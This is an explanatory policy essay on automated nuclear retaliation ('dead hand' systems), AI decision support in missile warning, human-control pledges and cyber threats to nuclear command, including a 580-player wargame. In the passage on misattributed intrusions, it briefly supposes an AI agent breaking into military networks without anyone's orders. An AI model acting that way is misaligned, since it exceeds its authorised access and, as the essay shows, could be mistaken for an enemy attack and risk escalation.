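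Several accounts omit the bunker crew. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would "automatically" trigger ICBM launches, and Reader Supported News describes the launch as following directly from the flashes and radioactivity that the sensors detect. Lowther and McGiffin's second article also omits the explosions, so a loss of contact is enough to launch the command missiles. RAND calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. That description fits Perimeter with or without the crew, since the officer in the bunker is junior and not part of the national leadership.

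According to the best evidence, a person makes the last decision. Yarynich told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the bunker "can" launch, stressing the word "can". He also said that before 1985 Soviet designers had produced several systems that needed no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected every one. A West Hawaii Today article on his career (2012) describes a handful of duty officers who might someday have to decide. Field and Beudot both say there are three officers in the bunker.

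These accounts are not all independent, because some of them originate with Yarynich. He was also describing a system designed in the 1980s. He told Thompson that Russia kept upgrading it, and he was not sure whether the final control was still a button or had become some kind of key. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved, but neither statement, as reported, shows whether the crew's role has changed. In *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson told ABC News that the system was in place but on lower alert than in the Cold War.

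The crew may not have had much freedom either. Thompson told Yarynich that the officers would be alone underground with every sensor indicating that the enemy had destroyed their country, and that soldiers learn to follow checklists. When Thompson asked what he would do in their place, Yarynich said he did not know. Still, a crew that would almost certainly launch after a real attack might hesitate if the readings made no sense or a telephone still worked.

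### A guarantee that lets leaders wait

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which is odd for a deterrent, because an enemy cannot fear a device he has never heard of. According to Thompson, the Soviet military did not even tell its own civilian arms negotiators, and he found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew. The United States, by contrast, told the Soviets all about its airborne command posts.

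The Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson another reason. They said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. After the United States deployed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. An official who believed he had to fire within those minutes or lose the chance might mistake a flock of geese for missiles and launch. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait. Zheleznyakov said it was meant to "cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because retaliation would follow whatever happened.

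Suppose a leader sees an ambiguous radar signal and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is a real attack. If he cannot count on a second strike, waiting carries a one in ten chance that the enemy will destroy his country and go unpunished, which he may find intolerable. If retaliation is certain, the enemy will be punished for an attack even if he waits. In either case, firing at once carries a nine in ten chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Guaranteed retaliation therefore removes his main reason for firing before he knows whether the attack is real.

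This is the best argument for a dead hand, but it rests on rather little evidence. Two men who had worked in the Soviet system offered it more than two decades later, and one of them was proud of having helped build Perimeter. In Thompson's account, neither cites a crisis in which a leader switched Perimeter on and then waited. The argument also depends on the leader trusting that retaliation is guaranteed. If he suspected that the command missiles would fail, or that an intruder had disabled them, he would be as hurried as before. Still, the logic is sound, and it is the same logic that ordinarily justifies a second-strike force.

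Lowther and McGiffin compare their system to Perimeter, which in their view let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike without losing the chance to reply, and they write that an American dead hand "would serve a similar purpose". But Perimeter can serve that purpose only because it waits for explosions. Their automatic mode would respond to inbound weapons and, as Field points out, would not necessarily wait for a detonation. A president who switched it on would gain no time to find out whether a warning was real, because the system would launch on that same warning in his place. Switching it on might still deter an enemy, but hasty leaders and false alarms would be as dangerous as ever.

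A cyber trigger eliminates the calming effect, because the machine would fire before there was a missile warning to examine. A system like Perimeter could in principle preserve that effect. Leaders who feared losing contact with their forces could switch the system on and concentrate on repairing the network, knowing that an actual nuclear attack would still trigger retaliation.

Even this would carry some risk, because the hacker might already have met one of the conditions by cutting the links to the leadership. A launch would then depend only on the explosion sensors and the crew. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together produced false evidence of war. Yarynich replied that there would still be at least one human hand to stop it. His defence of Perimeter therefore depends on the crew and would not apply to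 a fully automatic version.

### Which states need it most

States differ in how much they would gain from such a guarantee. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that risky forms of automation will appeal most to countries that fear losing their ability to launch a second strike. They add that a regime that fears a coup may prefer machines because a few trusted people can control them. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), point to a state that is losing a conventional war, or fears a rapid defeat, and wants its nuclear threats to be believed. They tested such threats in a survey experiment, but these threats are meant to coerce an opponent and have little to do with surviving a first strike.

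The Soviet Union of the early 1980s fits the description well. Its leaders thought they might have ten minutes, and they believed the United States was willing to start a nuclear war. Russia is harder to judge. Its submarines and its ICBMs on roads and rails make a disarming attack more difficult. But O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons could make a first strike feasible, with missile defences intercepting whatever Russia had left. While that fear lasts, Moscow has more reason than Washington to keep a dead hand.

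North Korea may have the strongest motive for automatic retaliation. Kim Jong Un has sole authority over the country's nuclear weapons, and South Korea and the United States have practised operations to eliminate its leadership. A law passed in 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system. In *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the Arms Control Association interprets the clause as an attempt to deter such operations by showing that eliminating the leadership would not stop retaliation.

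The clause is broad enough to cover a severe cyberattack, if Kim chose to read it that way, but it does not mention a machine. "Automatically" could mean that officers must carry out the prepared plan without asking again, which would be closer to predelegation. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes how Kim must balance a more useful deterrent against a highly personal system of rule. Any officer who can retaliate after Kim's death has some means of launching while he is alive, so Kim might see software as safer, though there is no public evidence that he has chosen it. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the 2022 provisions greatly increase the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

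In May 2026 several reports presented the clause as new. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* attributed it to Article 3 of the constitution North Korea revised in March. However, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*, translated by Pyongyang Examiner (2026), shows that Article 3 is about citizenship. The wording in the press is almost identical to that of the 2022 law, so the reports probably confused the two documents. The revision does strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, according to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, but it is poor evidence that North Korea has newly built a dead hand.

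The United States needs automatic retaliation least, mainly because of its submarines. O'Brien notes that some are always at sea with ballistic missiles, out of reach of an attack on Washington or the silos. Horowitz told Field that a state with a secure second strike can probably tolerate changes in the speed of an attack, because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike comes only after a first has killed many Americans. That is true, but launching sooner would not save most of them, because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. An earlier launch could keep the silo-based ICBMs from being destroyed on the ground, and it might hit enemy weapons not yet fired. Lowther and McGiffin's better argument is that a faster and more certain response would deter the enemy from attacking, but this would work only if the enemy doubted that the United States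 would retaliate from its submarines.

He might have some reason to doubt it, since the order might never be given or never arrive. The United States has other ways to deal with these problems of succession and communication. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts and redundant equipment, or restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that it could stay aloft longer. He also proposes sending submarines out with a letter of last resort, as Britain does. Such a letter doesn't rely on sensors or a network that an attacker could deceive or break into, but the captain who opens it may know very little about what has happened on land.

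## The case for keeping the decision human

Many opponents of automatic retaliation would still let software do more to sort warning data and look for intruders, with a person deciding what to do about the results. Other opponents doubt that anyone can make such a decision sensibly in a few minutes, however good the software, and want to change nuclear plans so that nobody has to. A state could do both, but a policy of waiting for proof could give its leader hours to decide, far more than the few minutes better software might save.

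### Software that advises

In a crisis, satellites and radars may produce more data than a warning crew can sort in time. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi considers the search for broken sensors especially useful, because technical failures caused several past false alarms. However, a filter that discards more false tracks may also discard a real one.

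AI could also help crews find intruders. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon currently gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority but has continued to work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. An intrusion alert gives a human crew reason to trust their screens less and to check with another sensor or by telephone before they report an attack, whereas under a cyber trigger the same alert would bring the launch closer.

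It is less certain that the crew would check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a fictional technical sergeant at a warning base in Colorado in 2028. He has always compared each alarm with the sensor's settings and raw output. A new machine-learning system no longer shows him the raw data, though he is still formally responsible for the assessment. When the system reports an incoming missile, he has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and pass it on, with nothing to base his assessment on.

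Falcone and colleagues also explain why a crew might come to trust such a system too much. Attacks are so rare that the software correctly reports "no attack" almost all the time, but that record is little evidence of how it would handle a real attack or a good forgery. A program that only printed "no attack" once an hour would be right 8,760 times in a peaceful year. The problem is worse when operators don't see the underlying data. An operator who receives only the words "attack in progress" can do little more than believe them or not, because he has no radar screen on which to look for the missile himself.

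Some evidence points in the other direction. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, describes a tabletop exercise in which players trusted human advice more than machine advice and discounted what the AI tools told them. The researchers do not know whether the players were just unfamiliar with the tools, and they think the distrust may fade with use. A sergeant who has worked with a reliable system for years is in a very different position from a player who first uses one in an exercise. Still, the result suggests a second way for decision support to fail. If people ignore the software when it correctly identifies a false alarm, they lose the benefit that justified installing it.

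Saving time does not guarantee better decisions. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike in a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. The strike was conventional, so it is only indirect evidence about missile warning. But software that saves a nuclear crew time would make them safer only if they spent that time checking.

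### Giving the person something to decide

A rule that a human must approve every launch would not help the sergeant in Colorado. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful in an age of AI only if cooperative security agreements turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards.

Several writers have proposed such safeguards. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options, and he wants testers to check conventional systems as well as nuclear ones for hidden effects. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), an opinion article by a former American nuclear planner, calls for the most dangerous AI systems to have a named person accountable for them, audit trails, a legal power to shut them down, and two-person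 control wherever the harm is irreversible.

Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relaying reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes a proposal to physically separate launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI. Intelligence would reach command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let data travel in one direction, with a human operator at the crossing. An intruder in the analytical network would receive nothing from the command centre but could still send it a forged report, so much would depend on whether the operator recognised the forgery.

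To exercise real control, the sergeant would need the raw data, a second source that does not run on the same software, and permission to report that he is unsure. Engineers and commanders could give him all of these. He would also need more than two minutes, and how long he has depends mainly on when the state plans to fire.

Better AI may make it harder to insist on a human decision. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with former American arms-control officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses what happens when AI outperforms people in areas where governments have required a human in the loop. Shanahan's answer is that machines cannot replicate human common sense, contextual understanding and moral judgement. That argument is weak, since he also expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work. A stronger reason to keep the human is that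 nobody can measure how well a program recognises a nuclear attack when there has never been one between two nuclear powers. A person who doubts the program can also wait without launching anything.

### Deciding now, firing later

Present American plans make waiting hard because they preserve the option of launching before the enemy's missiles land. Falcone and colleagues trace this option to 1979, when the United States feared a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its Minuteman ICBMs in their silos. The missiles had to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which left at most 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president and getting his decision.

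Under Admiral Winnefeld's "decide under attack", the president could respond to a warning by giving a strike order that takes effect later. Falcone and colleagues suggest that the president could ready the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground, to avoid alarming the other side if the warning was false. If he was more confident that the attack was real, he could send the bombers up too. If the warning then proved false, he would cancel the strike. If it was real and he died or lost contact, the forces could carry out the order they already had.

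A delayed order makes the president less likely to leave a real attack unanswered or to launch at a country that has not attacked. Perimeter's designers hoped to calm Soviet leaders in a similar way. In Winnefeld's version, though, the president considers the particular warning, and people carry out his decision.

The delay should also make a cyberattack less useful to an enemy. Falcone and colleagues imagine an enemy who combines a real nuclear strike with hacking, hoping the president will be too uncertain to retaliate. Such an enemy has less to gain if he expects delayed retaliation anyway. A terrorist group that forged a warning to start a war would, at worst, trigger an order that the president could still cancel.

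Falcone and colleagues identify one weakness, which is that an intruder could forge the same attack on several warning systems, provoke a delayed order, and then cut communications so that the cancellation never arrived. They think the delay would help, as would the other communication routes, which would all be intact because no attack had taken place. The risk depends heavily on what evidence the forces must have before they fire. Falcone and colleagues would accept either further agreement among sensors or confirmation that weapons have landed, but an intruder skilful enough to forge the first warning might forge the further agreement as well. Winnefeld's requirement of several confirmed explosions is safer, because those are much harder to fake.

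A state that waits before retaliating might lose weapons it could have fired. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. These findings weaken the case for firing quickly, but they cover only the weapons, not the communication links needed to fire them. A command network that has to work for hours after nuclear explosions must be much tougher than one that only has to deliver an order in the first half hour. States with few missiles and no secure submarines would also find waiting much harder to accept, and they have the strongest motive to automate.

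### Protecting the links

A decide-under-attack policy therefore needs communications that keep working after an attack. Wehsener and colleagues recommend that even NC3 engineers "assume breach", or design the system as though an intruder were already inside it. Crews would then need a way to confirm an order or a cancellation without relying on the suspect network. But in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 book chapter on delegating nuclear and cyber authority, Feaver and Geers judge that hardening a network against every possible worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if it could be done at all.

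Rivals also need a way to reach each other, so that a leader who discovers an intruder or sees a single unexplained missile track can ask the other side about it. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or its escalation. In September 2026, the Chinese and American governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A hotline is cheap compared with a new satellite network, but the person who answers may lie or know nothing about the intrusion. A call therefore can't prove that no attack is coming, though it can give a leader a reason to wait.

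Rivals could also agree to leave each other's command systems alone. The former planner in Townhall proposes a ban on "AI-directed strikes on nuclear command, control, and warning" and on the autonomous authorisation of strategic attack. If both sides complied, a leader who lost contact with his forces would have more reason to suspect a fault rather than an attack. But the first ban would still permit an ordinary bombing raid on a radar or an intrusion by human hackers. A ban on all attacks against nuclear command systems would protect them better.

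Such a ban would also require more of the states that signed it. Some warning and communications satellites serve conventional forces, so a state that promised to spare them would give up useful targets in a conventional war. The parties would have to agree on which systems count as nuclear, and might have to reveal some of them. They would also have to decide whether to ban spying. If spying were still allowed, a state that found foreign code in its network could not tell whether the other side had broken the agreement. Banning it would require each side to give up intelligence it considers vital.

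The United States might be reluctant for another reason. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and disable the weapons beforehand. The article points out that the usual assurances about a human in the loop do not address this use. A state could keep its promise to have a human in its own launch decision and still use AI to threaten its rival's ability to launch, which would give the rival a stronger motive to automate.

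### The older answer

Before anyone proposed using AI, the United States prepared for the danger of a dead or unreachable president by predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons. On 22 May 1957, President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use them in defined circumstances when time "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President". Feaver and Geers write that, from Eisenhower's administration to Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American general commanding NATO forces in Europe had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

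Feaver and Geers also describe Project Furtherance, which planned a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions so that commanders could respond against only one of the two countries, and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The original plan could have destroyed a country that had taken no part in the attack. Instructions written in advance carry this danger whether an officer or a computer follows them.

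The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these authorisations in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any exist today. Such authorisations still have an obvious appeal, and teams in wargames about hacked command systems have chosen them too.

The main advantage of predelegation is that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications. Feaver and Geers also prefer it to the legal line of succession, which could move too slowly in a nuclear war and might pass authority to an official who had never studied the war plans. With predelegation, the president can make the conditions as strict as he likes and take the authority back once communications return. It also costs almost nothing compared with hardening the whole network.

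The features that let a commander retaliate alone also create the dangers. He must already have everything he needs to fire, because a lock that requires a code from Washington could stop him from acting alone. His orders must also look authorised to everyone below him, so an unauthorised order would look the same. The president therefore depends on the commander's integrity, and on how he interprets instructions that planners wrote for situations they could barely imagine. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

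Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles that the United States once planned to fire at incoming bombers. These missiles were useful only if fired very quickly, and they would have exploded mainly over American and Canadian territory. Even so, Eisenhower accepted the policy reluctantly and worried about its effect on allies.

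A hacker who cut the president's communications might activate a commander's authority to launch, but could not make the commander use it. A commander with LeMay's outlook might need little persuading, so predelegation is safer than an automatic trigger only if the officers who hold the authority are cautious.

### What governments have promised

Official promises to keep humans in charge differ in what they cover. The American pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" applies to both informing and executing the president's decision. In the same year, the United States, Britain and France promised in a working paper submitted to the United Nations to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. He adds that the State Department used almost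 the same language in its draft of an international declaration on military AI, but the final version omits nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. But the wording covers only the decision itself, so each side could still use AI in the warnings and assessments a leader would rely on. Russia, the one state known to have built something close to a dead hand, joined neither this statement nor the 2022 working paper.

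The American promises have outlasted the administration that made them, at least in official statements. In March 2025, under President Trump, the head of Strategic Command told senators that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". A new administration can replace a posture review with its own, but only Congress can repeal its declaration in the 2025 defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action. That declaration is therefore more durable, but it mainly concerns how a president's decision is carried out and has less bearing on the software used to inform it.

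The nuclear-armed states were less willing to accept a rule written by others. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, which calls for people alone to control nuclear command systems and opposes letting AI initiate a strike. According to Pravda.Ru, no nuclear-armed state supported it, and the objection was that its vague language could restrict military development. The resolution is not binding. The refusal is compatible with the earlier pledges, because human control over a launch is a much narrower commitment than exclusive human control over whole command systems, where software already does much of the work.

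In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's version uses the term "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help in a nuclear crisis if one government needed to explain that an AI system had entered the other's networks without orders. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

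Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November he announced that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that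 AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The only text that the three largest nuclear powers issued together in Shenzhen does not mention AI. On 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Their declaration neither repeats nor withdraws the 2024 pledge, which still stands as a political statement but never had the force of a treaty. One of the two leaders who made that pledge has since left office.

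A state could keep the 2024 pledge and still do many of the things that worry critics. A president who approves a computer's recommendation within two minutes has made a human decision, and so has a commander who orders a launch under predelegated authority or a duty officer who orders one from Perimeter's bunker. Supporters of an American dead hand could argue that their automatic mode complies too, because the president would have chosen the responses and switched the system on. The pledge clearly rules out only a machine that chooses nuclear war without any instruction from a person, which hardly anyone has proposed.

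### Why pledges are hard to check

Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and inspectors can count warheads, but neither method reveals whether a launch program requires human approval. The American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin described would run in manual or automatic mode on the same equipment. An inspector could confirm that it was in manual mode, and an operator could switch it to automatic the next morning. Inspectors would learn more from the code, but few governments would risk showing such a secret system to their most likely attacker to prove their good faith.

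The former planner in Townhall writes that "Arms control that cannot be verified is theater", and proposes basing treaties on things others can observe, such as military deployments, prohibited missions and the amount of computing power. This might work for some military uses of AI, but it would be much harder with a retaliation trigger, which does not need a large data centre. Soviet engineers built most of one in secret with early 1980s computers.

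Wehsener and colleagues think a full arms-control regime would be hard to establish because the major powers are reluctant to limit technologies whose benefits they cannot yet judge, and specialists disagree about whether to regulate the technology or its uses. They instead recommend smaller confidence-building measures, including promises to limit certain uses, common safety standards, education for policymakers and better crisis communications. War on the Rocks also classes the new US-China channel as a confidence-building measure, since it is voluntary and has no way to enforce or verify compliance.

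A promise to keep humans in control may restrain some states even if no one can verify it. A government that wants to deter its enemies with automatic retaliation has to tell them about it, which would mean publicly breaking the promise. But a government could also want the system only as a private safeguard, as Soviet leaders apparently did, and build it in secret while still endorsing human control.

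## Does a cyberattack on command systems push leaders to escalate?

Keeping the launch decision human is safer than automating it only if people behave sensibly when they believe their command system can be hacked. In the largest experiment on the subject, players who learned that their own command system was vulnerable mostly became more careful. Many scholars expect leaders to behave badly, but so far this fear rests mainly on reasoning. A leader who thinks he is about to lose the ability to launch has a reason to fire while he still can, and a leader who finds an intruder in his warning network may take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

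### How a spy can look like an attacker

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains how a cyber operation might lead to inadvertent escalation, meaning a decision to use nuclear weapons that results from a misreading or an unforeseen effect. In a crisis, a state might hack its rival's command network only to check whether a launch was coming. If the rival's technicians found the malware, they might need more time to identify its purpose than their leaders had.

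Even proof that the program only copies files would not reassure them much. A foreign program inside a state's network proves that some of its defences have failed, whereas the state rarely knows whether its camouflage has fooled a spy satellite. The stolen data might also include the locations of mobile missiles, which an enemy would need for a counterforce attack (one aimed at nuclear forces or their command).

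An operation against purely conventional targets could cause the same alarm. Malware meant for an enemy's conventional forces might spread by mistake into a nuclear network. Acton points out that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so malware could spread through the networks that serve them. In a 2018 article quoted in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Acton argued that both sides in a conventional war would have strong incentives to attack command equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. These attacks could badly degrade each side's nuclear command, even if neither side meant to threaten it.

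The victim may also blame the wrong state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to the White House official Richard Clarke, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton does not claim that the American government acted on its mistake, but the case shows how easily officials can blame an enemy they are already focused on. Today the intruder might also be an AI agent that nobody had ordered to break in.

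A state may suspect a cyberattack when there has been none. A well-made attack can leave no sign, so a state with a capable enemy could reasonably suspect one even when its systems seem to be working normally. If an ageing component then fails, the operators may blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise have to take the blame themselves. This suspicion can last much longer than a false report of incoming missiles, which operators can dismiss fairly soon because nothing lands.

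A frightened state's response depends partly on how much of its arsenal it expects to lose. China and Russia already fear that the United States could disarm them, so Acton thinks they might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still had them. He considers a limited strike to terrify the opponent into backing down more likely than an attempt to destroy its whole arsenal. China and Russia might also take less drastic steps, such as dispersing mobile missiles, that would make nuclear use more likely later. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, and its leaders are more likely to misread interference with their early-warning system.

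Fear of hackers can also change how a state runs its nuclear forces in peacetime. The state might remove the electronic locks from its weapons in case an intruder used them to block an authorised launch. Or it might give launch authority in advance to the many lower-level officers who can order a launch without electronic communications. Acton cites interviews in which Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, found that military officers tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. The interviews are dated, but they are some of the only evidence in this debate about how officers with nuclear responsibilities thought.

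Acton does not believe that hackers could easily disable an arsenal. He calls a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, because nuclear-armed states probably have several partly redundant command systems and could find a way to launch without electronics given enough time. He thinks a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button". His argument holds as long as a leader believes the threat is worse than it is. Russian specialists disagree about how serious the threat is. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that Russia's strategic command systems are isolated and probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. Another, Sergey Rogov, thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. Specialists' opinions are only a rough guide to what a president would believe in a crisis, and Acton offers no case in which a nuclear-armed state escalated because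 of a hack.

### What the United States has threatened

An American president who misread an intrusion could consider nuclear retaliation, which the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open as a response to attacks on command systems. The review said the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". This went further than the 2010 review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

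The policy still appears to be in force. President Biden's 2022 review set a goal of moving towards declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but it kept the option of responding to non-nuclear strategic attacks. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan another formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed on 5 August that declaratory policy would not change. Their reported remarks concern non-nuclear strategic attacks in general, so the specific language on command systems still dates from 2018.

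The Pentagon has been working on a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. On 24 November two Democratic senators asked for a classified briefing on it, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. Officials have said it will recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Colby argued in August that leaders might refuse to order a large strategic strike whose consequences were out of proportion to the dispute. A smaller strike would be easier to order, perhaps also in response to a hack. Correll said the purpose was to make adversaries less willing to use their own nuclear weapons. Neither man, as reported, discussed cyberattacks.

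The threat of nuclear retaliation may persuade a rival to leave American command systems alone. But it cannot stop a rival's malware from spreading there by accident, or deter a third party whose involvement nobody suspects. In those cases, the president would be considering a nuclear response to something the accused government did not intend or did not do.

### A game with 580 players

No public record shows how leaders react when they learn that an enemy can disable their nuclear command system. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) therefore used a wargame to study the question in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams between May 2018 and May 2020, at the US Naval War College, universities and the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online.

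Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State, claims the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams discussed each crisis, chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan. Each player then filled in a survey about their reasons.

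The researchers randomly assigned teams to have a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither (the control group). Teams with an exploit learned that they had a tool that could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and teams with a vulnerability learned that Other State had such a tool against them. The two descriptions were almost identical. Each tool had a high probability of success, would work for an unknown length of time and was relatively covert, though the victim might eventually trace it.

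| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on the opponent's NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30% (with the row below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (with the row above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, none of the teams with only a vulnerability used them, even though these teams should have been the most likely to if fear of losing control leads to a first strike. They were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert, although 81% of all teams had done so by then.

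The percentages for nuclear use are based on very few teams, roughly five of the 24 with only an exploit and three of the 26 with both. Chance could easily explain the difference between those two groups. Chance is a much less convincing explanation for why all eight teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, even though 47 teams had none. If exploits made no difference, this result would occur less than once in 200 tries.

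### Why the vulnerable teams held back

After the first scenario, 60% of players whose teams had only a cyber vulnerability said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. Some explained that their own weapons might not work. One wrote that the team "thought NC3 might be compromised", and another doubted whether the country's deterrent was real. No team's written plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

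This is good evidence against the idea that a hackable command system makes people rush to fire. But if a hacked state's leaders hold back because they doubt their own deterrent, an enemy who can create that doubt may find it safer to attack. Supporters of automated retaliation want to prevent this hesitation.

The vulnerability affected teams differently if they could hack back. In the first scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that were also vulnerable. Some players on the vulnerable teams said the vulnerability had restrained them. By the second scenario this restraint had largely disappeared, and 92% of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability attacked Other State's command system. One team reasoned that it had to assume its own system was compromised, so it would attack Other State's to buy time. Fear of a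 cyberattack led these players to launch their own, but it seldom led them to use nuclear weapons.

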